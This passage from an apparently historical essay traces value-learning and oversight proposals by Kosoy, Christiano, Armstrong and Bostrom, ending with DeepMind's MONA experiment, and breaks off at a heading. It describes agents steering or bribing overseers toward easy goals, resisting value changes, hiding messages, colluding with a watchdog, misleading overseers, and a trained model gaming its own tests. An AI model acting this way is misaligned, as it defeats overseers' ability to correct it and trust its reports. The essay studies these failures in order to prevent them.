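Once the learner had completed enough rounds with different agents, the programmers would show it records of human beings. To score well in training, it would have had to learn to separate the agents' goals from their mistakes, and Kosoy hoped this skill would carry over to humans.

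Christiano doubted that the training would work unless the simulated agents were about as sophisticated as real people. But anyone able to simulate something even vaguely human-like would already have a powerful AI, and would need to solve the alignment problem before the training could begin. Kosoy replied that the practice agents had to be only as complex as the AI's own models of people. Christiano thought they had to meet a much stricter requirement: the AI must be unable to tell them from humans. For example, an AI might recognize that humans can solve Sudoku puzzles even if it could not solve one the way a human does. It would then notice that its practice agents could not solve them either.

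Another objection concerned step 5. Suppose somebody would be very unhappy if the AI's output contained a secret message, hidden so well that it looks like random noise. The programmers can state this preference precisely but have no efficient way to check whether an output violates it. Kosoy had assumed it was enough for the programmers to be able to generate examples with their correct scores. Such examples are enough to train a predictor, but an agent that chooses its own outputs needs someone to score whatever it produces. Kosoy agreed and strengthened the condition so that the programmers must also be able to estimate the value of any answer the learner gives.

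Christiano agreed that Kosoy's setup nearly met this condition, but doubted that human values would, because even a complete description of what people value might be impossible to evaluate in practice. Kosoy came to think that Christiano's hypothetical deliberation might be workable after all.

### Agents that avoid learning

The robot in the meadow asked its owner because knowing the answer would help it. Stuart Armstrong of FHI found that other value learners would prefer not to learn which goal is right. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one unit if it turns out to be the right goal.

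If the agent asks, it will bake one cake if the programmers say "cake" and cause three deaths if they say "death". A badly designed agent judges both outcomes by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death, so asking is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent does that instead.

The remedy is to judge each outcome by the values the agent would hold there. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

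This is not enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake", but its values stay evenly divided until they say it. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while silence is still worth 1.5. If cakes were easy and deaths hard, the same agent would give up something of value to make sure it heard "cake". Armstrong called this motivated value selection and listed ways to get a preferred answer, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, asking leading questions, or bribing and threatening them.

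To prevent it, Armstrong required that no action change the probability the agent expects to give to any candidate:

E[P(u is correct) after action a] = P(u is correct) now

Armstrong called this rule conservation of expected ethics. An agent that satisfies it can still learn. Asking may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the average of the possible results is 0.5. But an agent that is certain it will hear "cake" must already give "cake" a probability of 1.

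Armstrong then found a case where an agent can satisfy the rule and still avoid asking about its values. The agent knows that either cakes or deaths will be easy to produce, three at a time, but it doesn't know which. If it expects to be told that the right goal is the hard one, the probability of "cake" stays at 0.5, so the rule holds. But hearing this would lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids asking. Armstrong therefore strengthened the rule to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy". He did not know how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger rule, and suspected the rule might be too strict to be useful.

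Designers could avoid some of this by treating the right utility function as a fixed unknown and the programmers' answers only as evidence about it. The agent then learns nothing from an answer that it can already predict or has obtained by a bribe. The problem arises when designers let the answer itself determine what is right. Dewey's equation allows either choice because it does not specify P(U | h). Armstrong noted that the equation can also fail to distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent.

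His other solution is a payment that makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When the agent switches from u to v, its new utility is

v − E(v if the switch happens) + E(u if the switch fails)

If an agent expects 10 units of utility from keeping its utility function u and 4 after switching to v, it would normally lose 6 units by switching. The correction subtracts the 4 and adds the 10, so the agent expects 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 after the switch and has no reason to resist it. The agent also has no reason to tamper with the process to get an easier goal worth 7, because it would then expect 7 − 7 + 10 = 10. But an indifferent agent has no reason to protect the machinery that updates its values, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

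Armstrong was an insider who also published on blogs. His post "Cake, or death!" is dated 25 October 2012 on LessWrong's index page *Value Learning*, more than two years before the paper. In the paper, he modelled his rule about ethics on a rule about evidence, which he credited a LessWrong post with stating first, and he thanked Christiano, Yudkowsky and Dewey for their help. He did not cite Kosoy or Hibbard, who counted motivated value selection as a case of a problem he called "inconsistency". Armstrong also left open the question Kosoy was trying to answer, how to make an agent converge on values that are good for people.

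### What later theory kept

Christiano wrote in 2015 about the difficulty of inferring goals from imperfect behaviour. Three years later, Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it plans. A smoker may be a competent planner who wants cigarettes, a weak-willed one who wants to be healthy, or one who plans so badly that she always gets the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the wrong ones can be just as simple.

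Kosoy responded with a new measure, which compares the length of a goal with the length of the programs that achieve it. Leaving aside the cost of describing the agent's beliefs, the measure is

g = (length of the shortest program that does at least as well) − (length of U)

Suppose no program shorter than a million bits plays chess as well as a certain engine, and "win at chess" takes 10,000 bits to describe. Then g is 990,000, and it makes sense to say that the engine is trying to win. The contrived goal "play exactly these moves" takes about as many bits to describe as the engine, so its g is close to zero. This deals with the contrived utility functions that were a problem for Kosoy's first criterion.

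Kosoy conjectured that any agent with a high enough g has a well-defined utility function, which would contradict Armstrong's conclusion, but later thought the formal statement was probably false as written. The measure also assumes the agent is good at getting what it wants. This assumption rules out the perfectly perverse smoker, but it doesn't determine which of an ordinary person's habits are mistakes.

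Later work also kept the idea of an agent inside the physical world. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel replaced the idealized universe of 2014 with joint hypotheses about physics and computation. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations a given universe is running, so the agent can find itself among them.

Others have returned to the same questions, sometimes without using the 2014 terms. In the discussion of another LessWrong post, *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, a participant considered defining intelligence as the ability to reach many different goals. A paperclip maximizer would never steer towards a world without paperclips, so the definition seems to require separating its goal from the rest of its machinery. In February 2025, Joar Skalse published a LessWrong series about how far one can identify a reward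 function from behaviour, and what happens when the assumptions about the person are wrong.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that simple utility functions have obscured a useful source of evidence about what people value. People hold many of their values for reasons, so an AI can infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. A smoker's reasons for wanting to be healthy might then be stronger evidence of what she values than the number of cigarettes she smokes.

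In the earlier discussions, Kosoy expected a rigorous version of the intelligence measure "soon enough". The wider research programme was still going more than a decade later. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to February 2025 and January 2026 calls for people to mentor.

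## What Bostrom's Superintelligence took from blog posts, 2013–2015

The proposals described so far had few readers outside LessWrong and a handful of AI conferences until Bostrom (2014) explained some of them to a general audience in *Superintelligence*. In the acknowledgements he wrote that ideas had leaked out of the project while he was working on it, that others had come in from outside, and that he could not document every influence. We therefore can't tell from the book who thought of what first, but its notes and twenty-page bibliography show what he credited to blogs.

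### What Bostrom cited

The bibliography marks twelve entries as blog material, six of them from LessWrong or its wiki. Most have little to do with an AI's goals and cover subjects such as the nervous systems of worms, planets around red dwarf stars and silk smuggling in the sixth century. Four concern how to design a safe AI: Christiano's 2012 essay, Wei Dai's 2009 post on decision theory, a comment by Karnofsky from the 2012 argument about tool AI, and a post by Bostrom on acting under moral uncertainty.

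Bostrom was willing to cite a blog post, and even a single comment under one, so an idea's informal origin is unlikely to be the whole reason he left it out. Personal contact may have mattered more. He thanked about sixty people for extensive discussions, and Christiano is the only one of them among the six outsiders who did most of the work between 2012 and 2016. Of those six, only Christiano and Dai appear in the bibliography. Timing explains some of the gaps, since the latest access date in the bibliography is 29 October 2013 and Kosoy's posts on value learning date from 2014.

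| Idea | Where it appears | Source Bostrom gives |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) | Chapter 13 | Yudkowsky's 2004 paper |
| Value learner | Chapter 12 | Dewey's 2011 conference paper |
| Christiano's formal definition | Chapter 12 | The April 2012 blog post |
| Updateless decision theory (UDT) | Chapter 13 | Dai's 2009 LessWrong post |
| An AI may understand a goal without caring about it | Chapter 12 | None |
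| Distant superintelligences may extort an AI | Chapter 13 | None |
| The shortest program may not be a person | Missing from the account of Christiano's definition | – |

The two uncredited ideas have close parallels on LessWrong. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could know exactly what its programmers meant and be indifferent to it. Bensinger drew the same distinction in arguing against Loosemore in 2013. Bostrom also wrote that an AI's decision theory might determine whether superintelligences it merely hypothesizes can extort it, and that a policy of refusing blackmail would deter anyone from trying. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the thread about Slepnev's unnamed argument. But these parallels don't show that Bostrom took either idea from a comment thread. Yudkowsky, whom he thanked, could have told him about both.

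### Value loading

Chapter 12 is about what Bostrom calls the value-loading problem, or how to get an AI to adopt a chosen goal as its own. Timing is part of the difficulty. *Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group on the book, quotes his explanation that a simple AI may be unable to represent human values at all, while one clever enough to represent them may resist any attempt to change its existing goals.

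Bostrom reviews eight methods for giving an AI values. He considers reinforcement learning unpromising, because a clever agent would seize control of its reward signal, and he considers artificial evolution even less promising. He calls value learning a research programme and not yet a usable technique, but thinks it might be the ideal solution if somebody could make it work.

Bostrom explains value learning with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper inside and tells the AI to realize whatever the paper describes. The AI can't see the text, but it can guess that "minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering" is more likely than an instruction to cover all lakes with plastic bags. It has a reason to learn more about the values, and to avoid doing anything irreversible in the meantime.

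Even this simple goal is hard to state safely. It has to refer to the paper as it was at a certain time, or the AI could replace the text with a value that is easier to achieve, such as that every integer have a larger one. So the programmers also have to define time. If they define it by the movements of a clock, the AI may conclude that it can change the time by moving the clock's hands.

For the formal version, Bostrom adapts Dewey's equation, which he credits and reprints in a note. The AI takes the action y that makes this sum as large as possible:

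Σ_w P(w | E, y) · Σ_U U(w) · P(V(U) | w)

Each w is a possible world, E is all the evidence the AI has, and each U is a candidate utility function. V(U) is the statement that U passes V, a test for being the right utility function. In the envelope example, V(U) means "U describes the values on the paper". Dewey had written only a probability for U. Bostrom spelled out the test, which made it clear what is missing. The equation works with any V, so somebody has to supply a good one.

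The list of possible worlds is another weak point, because an AI can't learn that it lives in a world its designers left off the list. Bostrom suggests in a note that if nineteenth-century scientists had drawn up such a list from their physics, they would probably have left out curved spacetime and the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics.

One suggestion for V comes from Yudkowsky's 2001 report. The AI's goal is to bring about some property F, but at first its only information about F is that its programmers are probably trying to describe it when they talk about "friendliness". The AI treats their statements as evidence about F rather than as its definition, so it can correct a typing error in their instructions, or even a confusion in their thinking.

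### Christiano's proposal in the book

Two more suggestions share a box with the title "Two recent (half-baked) ideas". One is Christiano's 2012 definition and the other is Bostrom's own.

In the equation, Christiano's V(U) means "U is the utility function this person would report, given an ideal environment and an arbitrarily powerful computer". Bostrom presents only this simpler variant, in which the person returns a whole utility function. This variant is less vulnerable than the essay's first version to the objection, raised on LessWrong, that the AI could influence the person.

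Bostrom considers the key innovation to be that the definition needs no working model of the person's brain, since the technology for emulating brains may not be ready in time. He suggests using gigabytes of neuroimaging and other measurements as the data.

Bostrom's assessment of the proposal was friendly but brief. He found it hard to summarize because it involves "a series of arcane considerations". In the chapter's summary table, he listed it with his own idea among the shortcuts worth exploring.

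Bostrom says only that the simplest model "might" turn out to be an emulation of the person. He doesn't mention the hazards Christiano described in 2011, which may be the worst flaw in Christiano's own proposal. In the next chapter, Bostrom criticizes simplicity-based priors for a different reason. They typically give zero probability to any universe that a computer could not simulate, so an AI that used one could never discover that it lived in such a universe.

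Slepnev's argument is missing too. That is easier to understand, because LessWrong's moderation rule had kept it from being stated in public.

Bostrom called the sealed room with the volunteer in it a "crypt", but the word does not appear in the box or its notes. It appears in a LessWrong exchange, where a reader who had often heard "Paul-boxing" asked whether the proposal had a standard name. Christiano mentioned "crypt", which he thought unflattering, and apologized for never having come up with a name himself. Bostrom may have used the word only in conversation or in a draft.

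### Bostrom's Hail Mary

Bostrom used the name "Hail Mary" for an AI that tries to do what other superintelligences would want it to do. The name comes from American football, where it means a long, desperate pass at the end of a game. The hope is that civilizations elsewhere have built superintelligences, or will, and that some of these have values close to ours. Our AI would not need to contact them. It would estimate what kinds of superintelligence are likely to arise and weight each kind's preferences by its probability.

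Pointing an AI at the preferences of alien superintelligences sounds harder than pointing it at human values, but Bostrom saw two possible advantages. Superintelligences may be distinctive enough for a piece of code to recognize them in the AI's model of the world. They could also state their preferences exactly, as a program, which people can't do. The AI could predict what instructions an alien superintelligence would give if a window popped up in its field of view, showing the AI's source code and a request for instructions, and then follow them. But programmers might have to write the code that recognizes superintelligences before they know how their AI will represent the world, and Bostrom did not know how to do that.

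Bostrom also considered telling the AI to copy whatever physical structures alien superintelligences build. The AI would need a measure of similarity for when it couldn't copy them exactly, and by a crude measure a brain might be more similar to a Camembert cheese than to a computer emulating that brain.

Both of the half-baked ideas define V by referring to a mind whose conclusions the AI has to predict. Christiano's definition refers to a human and works even if no other intelligent life exists, provided that the shortest program really is that human. The Hail Mary avoids this problem but has a worse one, because it depends on other civilizations that may not share our values or may not exist. It also fails if every civilization tries it, since then no superintelligence has values of its own for the others to defer to.

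The two also differ over outside influence. A distant civilization that plants messages for other people's AIs is a hazard for Christiano's definition, but one version of the Hail Mary relies on such messages, with the AI looking for "beacons" that friendly superintelligences have set up to tell it what to value. Bostrom saw some of the danger and proposed filters. For example, the AI might put more trust in a superintelligence that started as a brain emulation, and ignore extra copies that a superintelligence had made of itself.

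Bostrom soon developed the idea further in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), adding a version that works by trade. He dated the first draft 12 December and the revised one a week later. The programmers give their AI a minor wish that it cannot fulfil itself but that aliens can fulfil with very few resources, such as having a particular data file, a "cookie", in every region of the universe. Alien AIs that work out what it wants can make the file and get some influence over it in return. The two sides don't need to exchange messages, because each acts on its prediction of the other.

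Leaving out a tiny correction term, and assuming the main goal never scores below zero, the AI's utility is

U = U₁ · (1 + γ · U₂)

where U₁ is its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that have made a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose an attempt to build in human values has failed, and the result is a paperclip maximizer with 10^11 galaxies. With γ = 0.1, persuading another 1 percent of alien AIs to make cookies multiplies its utility by 1.001, so it would pay up to about 10^8 galaxies for that. If the aliens capture 1 percent of this, 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and those values carry 1 percent of the weight in their decisions, people still get about 100 galaxies. Bostrom says a thousand, because he puts the price at 10^9, ten times what his formula gives. The error hardly matters, since every percentage in the example is invented. A small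 concern for people could still go a long way if there is enough to share.

Bostrom regarded all of this as second best, to fall back on if nobody worked out how to implement CEV in time.

### Where "indirect normativity" came from

Christiano took the term "indirect normativity" from Bostrom, although his essay appeared on his personal blog two years before Bostrom's book. The essay attributes the term to Bostrom, and Christiano wrote most of it while visiting FHI, Bostrom's institute. Superintelligence then used Christiano's formal construction and cited the essay. The blog made the proposal public and gave Bostrom something to cite, but he probably would have heard of it anyway.

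Chapter 13 of the book covers indirect normativity. In it, Bostrom considers what goal people should choose if they could load any goal into an AI. He doubts that they could write down the right one. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. In the survey he cites, the most popular of three main approaches had about 26 percent support. Even someone who was sure that only pleasure matters would have to decide, for example, whether two identical copies of a brain feel twice as much pleasure as one.

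Bostrom proposes a principle of epistemic deference. A superintelligence's beliefs will probably be more accurate than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever we can. Indirect normativity applies this principle to the choice of the superintelligence's goal.

Bostrom's main example is Yudkowsky's CEV, and he also discusses its forerunners in academic philosophy. One objection to CEV is that nobody could find out what an idealized humanity would want. Bostrom replies, much as Christiano's defenders on LessWrong do, that people can already make sensible guesses about this, so a superintelligence can too. He adds that the AI would infer from these guesses that it shouldn't try to improve them by running huge numbers of simulations full of suffering.

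Christiano is absent from this chapter, although "indirect normativity" is in the title of his essay. The index lists him only for two pages of chapter 12. One reason may be that his 2012 definition covers both what the goal is and how to specify it to a machine, which the book treats in separate chapters.

Christiano's proposal has a political disadvantage compared with CEV. Bostrom repeats Yudkowsky's argument that if an AI's goal depends on what all of humanity would want, people have less reason to fight over who builds it. He imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both accept CEV because each expects everyone else to agree with them after enough reflection. Neither would as readily accept a goal that depends on one volunteer, unless they trusted that person to consult everybody. But Christiano gave a definition, whereas Bostrom admits that CEV is only an outline.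 For instance, nobody has settled whether it should include the dead, animals, or people not yet born.

Other kinds of indirect normativity have their own problems. An AI told to do whatever is morally right might discover that maximizing pleasure is morally right, and convert everything, including people, into machinery for producing it. Bostrom would rather reserve the Milky Way for humanity and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. He also considers telling the AI to do what we mean. But explaining what that involves requires asking what we would choose if we knew more and had longer to think, which leads back to CEV.

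### Readers of the draft and the book

In 2013, MIRI ran a reading group for people close to the institute to discuss a draft of the book. Bostrom thanks Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, among others, for especially detailed comments.

Katja Grace's online reading group, announced on LessWrong on 31 August 2014, was open to everyone and covered a section of the book each week, following a reading guide by MIRI. Grace's posts summarized the section and linked to related work, so they often led readers from the book to the informal writing behind it. *Superintelligence 14* links to the LessWrong wiki's page on CEV for readers who want "a taste of indirect normativity" before the relevant chapter. *Superintelligence 20* mentions Kaj Sotala's work on teaching an AI human concepts and a long dispute about whether human values are really so complex.

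Grace also included critics, among them the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom had overestimated the difficulty of value loading. Davis argued that a superintelligence able to manipulate people would have to understand their morality, and he did not see why it would then be so hard to get it to follow that morality. He proposed choosing a group of admirable dead people, whom the AI couldn't influence, and forbidding the AI to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. One reader objected that if the programmers identify these people by their biographies, the AI could rewrite the books. This is the envelope problem again, and a goal that refers to the people themselves would avoid it. Like Christiano's definition, Davis's rule relies on predicting what absent people would say.

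The following week's post, *Superintelligence 21*, covered the box with the two half-baked ideas. One participant found these the most interesting part of the reading, simply because they were unfamiliar. Another suspected that Christiano's proposal might be as hard as the problem it was meant to solve. A third worried that an AI following the Hail Mary would simulate, and so create, vast numbers of alien minds. This participant suggested pointing the AI at a slightly different humanity instead, one that had taken AI safety seriously and waited a few hundred years before building anything. That change would remove the aliens and bring Bostrom's idea much closer to Christiano's.

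By then Christiano had a newer proposal, and Grace quoted it at length in the same post under the heading "Another view". It describes an AI that takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly, so nobody has to load values into it. Grace recommended the full post and suggested that readers investigate whether this idea and the two from the book were feasible.

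## Approval-directed agents, 2014

On 1 December 2014, Christiano published the proposal that Grace quoted to the reading group. He put it on Medium, a general blogging site where readers can comment on single sentences, and posted a short notice on MIRI's new research forum for broader discussion. He wrote in the notice that he usually argued the other side, that powerful AI would have goals, but did not think the question was settled.

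### Rating actions instead of outcomes

In *Approval directed agents*, a person called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom has to rate anything, because Arthur only needs to predict his ratings.

About a year later Christiano restated the rule in *Abstract approval-direction*. There V(a) is how good the overseer would judge the action a to be after reflection. With E for the agent's expectation, the usual rule and the new one are:

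Goal-directed agent: take the action a with the highest Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Approval-directed agent: take the action a with the highest E[V(a)]

| | Maximizing U | Maximizing V |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a number | Every possible outcome | Every action the agent could take now |
| What the agent predicts | What the world will be like after each action | What the overseer would say about each action |
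| Who decides whether a risk is worth taking | The agent, by calculating with U | The overseer, whose answer the agent predicts |
| What people define beforehand | A rule that covers every possible future | An overseer and a way of reflecting |

Suppose a woman asks her software assistant to book a doctor's appointment this week, but the earliest opening is in three weeks. The assistant can book that appointment and put her on the waiting list, which has a 30 percent chance of producing something sooner. Or it can book the appointment, then phone another patient, pretend to be the clinic and cancel that patient's visit, which has a 95 percent chance of freeing a place this week.

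If U assigns 1 to an appointment this week and 0.4 to one in three weeks, joining the waiting list has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. Making the fake call has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97, so a goal-directed assistant makes the call. An approval-directed assistant predicts how the woman would rate each action. If it predicts 0.8 for the waiting list and 0 for the call, it joins the waiting list.

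The programmers could have included the other patient in U only if they had thought of it. The woman doesn't need to have thought about fake calls before, as long as the assistant can predict how she would react to one.

A LessWrong reader asked whether taking the action with the highest expected rating wasn't just another kind of goal-directed behaviour. The agent does maximize V(a), but V(a) is the expected rating of the present action only. A scheme to get better ratings from Hugh tomorrow therefore doesn't raise today's score unless Hugh would approve of the scheme.

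### How much the overseer has to know

A utility function defined through reflection, like the one Christiano proposed in 2012, would also have ruled out the fake call. But it requires someone to judge whole worlds, which he thought took far more wisdom than judging actions.

"Approval-directed agents" uses an example with two boxes to show why rating an action takes less information than rating its outcome. One box contains a diamond, and the AI's evidence suggests that it is probably box A, say with probability 0.7. Rating the outcome requires finding out where the diamond is, but the overseer can rate the action just by looking at the same evidence and concluding that A is the better choice. An AI that predicts this conclusion picks A, which is the best it could do with that evidence.

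In the 2014 proposal, the reflection can be short. Christiano worried that the person in his 2012 definition might, after thinking for a very long time, stop caring about the real world or decide that it was a simulation. A few hours of reflection at a desk are much less likely to have that effect, and real people can do it. They can rate a sample of actions, and the AI can learn from the ratings. Christiano thought this turned a speculative scheme into "something we could literally build today".

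In 2014 he had been less sure how to define V in practice. The easiest case he considered was a system that could assign a probability to any English sentence. The programmers would ask it what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to rate the action from 0 to 1. No such system existed then, and one reader later objected that understanding language was far from simple. Today's language models can answer this kind of question, though not always reliably.

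Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh rates them. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh rates the right choice 1 and the wrong one 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano recommended that Hugh penalize a needless detour only slightly. If Hugh rates a needless detour 0.999, the expected rating of a detour rises to 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.999, which is higher than the 0.99 for driving across, so Arthur takes the detour. Christiano also recommended that Hugh rate each choice by what Arthur knew at the time.

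### Mistakes and unanswered questions

An AI with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people would change the goal if they found out. Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to fail more gently. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, behaves carelessly too. People would soon notice, unless Hugh had approved of actions that concealed the problem.

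The agent also looks for flaws in its own design if Hugh would approve, and it lets him replace its reasoning or even its overseer. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky had asked for an agent that lets people switch it off. Under Christiano's rule, an agent firmly ordered to shut down does so if Hugh would rate obedience higher, even if it expects to be more useful running. Yudkowsky had also described an AI that takes its user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. Christiano pointed out that an agent wouldn't need to be very intelligent to predict that the user would disapprove.

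Christiano thought the rule also made several problems on MIRI's research agenda less urgent. A goal-directed agent with a bad decision theory may keep it forever, since it uses that same theory to judge any replacement. An approval-directed agent lets its overseer choose the theory and settle questions such as how to handle infinite utilities. Kosoy had needed a universe of idealized hardware to define an agent that protects its own computer from being crushed by an anvil, whereas Arthur only has to know that Hugh would disapprove of letting that happen.

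Relying on an overseer's approval does not answer the underlying questions. An overseer who can't tell that a decision theory is bad will approve of its recommendations. Christiano admitted that the approach also leaves the question of self-doubt unanswered. The agent behaves cautiously because its overseer wants caution, and we learn little about how a reasoner should allow for flaws in its own reasoning.

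One reader on MIRI's forum liked that the agent depends on its overseer, and noticed that an overseer could make it behave like a tool or an oracle. Karnofsky's tool would then be one possible approval-directed agent. Another reader called the proposal promising but said that most of their detailed comments on Medium were critical.

### Bootstrapping

Arthur, the agent, takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, his overseer, so a powerful agent is of limited use to a weak overseer. Christiano saw several ways around this limit. Hugh can think for hours about a choice that Arthur makes in a millisecond. He can also rate smaller steps. If he rates how a chess program searches through possible moves, instead of the moves it finally picks, the program may play far better than he does.

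In a second post, on 21 December 2014, Christiano suggested that the agent help its own overseer. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Arthur proposes an action.
2. The system usually carries it out, but sometimes asks Hugh for a rating instead.
3. Before answering, Hugh can consult Arthur.
4. Arthur learns from the rating.

A lawyer might oversee an agent that drafts contracts. At first the agent can do little more than look up definitions, but this helps the lawyer judge its drafts. After training on those judgments, the agent can also find contradictions between clauses. The lawyer then notices mistakes they would have missed before, so the next round of training uses better judgments. Christiano hoped that this could continue until technology, rather than the overseer, limited what the agent could do.

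The process can go wrong at the start, because a weak overseer has to recognize which changes are improvements. One reader worried that a manipulator could persuade Hugh to hand over the job of overseer, and suggested that the AI be very suspicious of any change of overseer.

Errors may also accumulate. A critic of a later plan, in which each generation of AI would judge the next, expected each new model to be no better aligned than its predecessor, and probably worse. If each generation had a 2 percent chance of picking up an unnoticed flaw, the chance of 50 generations passing without one would be 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Later overseers might find and fix some flaws, but not the ones that affect how they look for flaws.

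Christiano had recommended passing the advice of powerful assistants through a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" before anybody read it. He withdrew this safeguard after realizing that the assistants and the watchdog might cooperate without any explicit arrangement, in which case the watchdog's lower intelligence would not protect anyone.

At OpenAI, Christiano turned bootstrapping into a training method called iterated amplification. Christiano and Amodei presented it as a way for people to supervise tasks they can't do or judge directly. Their work on it was still preliminary, and they expected later versions to include feedback from real people.

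### Objections and answers

Christiano divided the remaining difficulties into defining V and building a machine that maximizes it. He thought a goal-directed agent would face much the same difficulties with U, and that a better theory of rational agents would not help much with either. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers goal-directed agents, but it does not solve the difficulties.

#### Misleading the overseer

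An AI that learns from ratings has an incentive to propose actions that look better than they are. In the worst case, reading the proposal might itself distort the overseer's judgment. Christiano acknowledged that some safety researchers considered this a fatal flaw. He answered that the incentive exists only when a person will see the proposal, not when the system carries out the action without showing it to anyone.

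One reader imagined a computer powerful enough to show every possible action to a simulated Hugh, who turns a dial to show his approval. The search would find whichever description brainwashes him. Someone replied that the danger is greatest when the computer searches through long sequences of actions and Hugh rates each sequence as a whole. If he rates one action at a time, the search has fewer options to choose from. The respondent also stressed that Hugh should be smarter than the process that generates the proposals, which makes the scheme's safety depend on bootstrapping.

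If Arthur, the AI, learns V from examples, someone other than Hugh might enter false ratings, and Arthur could act on them as soon as it expected them to appear. The simplest program that explains Hugh's ratings might also be one run by simulators with their own plans, as in the argument about the universal prior.

#### Actions the overseer can't understand

The two-box argument assumes that the overseer can learn everything the AI knows. Real people would have perhaps a week of work with AI assistants to do this, and Christiano called it a big open question whether that would be enough. Even a simple system can be hard to understand. For example, it is much easier to train a drone to fly well than to train it to explain why a particular motor adjustment was right.

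In a later version of the proposal, Christiano added a second AI that looks for faults in the first one's suggestion while a person decides on a score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the same problem a key challenge for almost any alignment plan, and suggests having two copies of a model critique each other's answers for a human judge.

#### Overseers who are less able than the agent

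When Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence goes unused. Christiano considered this a serious problem that could be fixed by trial and error, though it could still determine whether anyone used the method. He later proposed a standard for success. If some AI can do a task with a given amount of resources, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it with not much more, and without side effects that its operator would dislike. For example, if an AI could design a rocket to make more paperclips, people should be able to get the rocket without the paperclips. Christiano was cautiously optimistic that his agents would meet this standard, but he had no proof.

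#### Goals inside the agent

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide what to calculate and what to remember. It might make these decisions in a goal-directed way, choosing whatever leads to accurate predictions. Christiano thought this was probably the most important question for further research.

He suggested giving each internal decision i its own rating function Vᵢ. Arthur would then do a calculation because Hugh would approve of doing it. Such an agent would not look for actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake, since Hugh would not approve of the search. A critic could not see how this removed Hugh's errors instead of moving them to the internal decisions. Hugh can make mistakes about internal steps too, and he probably understands them less well.

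The alternative is to make every internal decision so as to raise V(a). This did not alarm Christiano, because he doubted that a flawed notion of goals could do irreversible damage while the agent was choosing a single action. His one counterexample was extortion, in which an outsider uses threats to make the part of the AI that manages its memory forget a critical fact.

Christiano's argument works best for an agent whose parts somebody designed. A trained system may acquire a goal that persists from one action to the next. In 2014 Christiano thought that a blind search through possible agents probably couldn't produce an approval-directed one. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible, and an agent selected for high ratings might likewise end up pursuing something else. He later came to think that gradient descent, the method developers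 use to train neural networks, probably could produce such agents. Nearly all powerful AI now comes from this kind of training, so the proposal's usefulness depends heavily on whether he was right.

### MONA, a test in trained systems

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the idea called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They mention Christiano's post as earlier work with a similar aim.

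They were trying to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They were especially concerned with hacks that take several steps, because an early step can make a later evaluation unreliable. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans by giving an action credit for everything that follows from it. With s for the current situation, the two methods score an action a as follows:

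Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + the expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here r and rᴵ are the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can learn long plans only if the overseer sees why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, under this scoring, the agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

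#### Writing tests and code

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act like a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

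After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was cheating. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

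#### Reviewing loan applications

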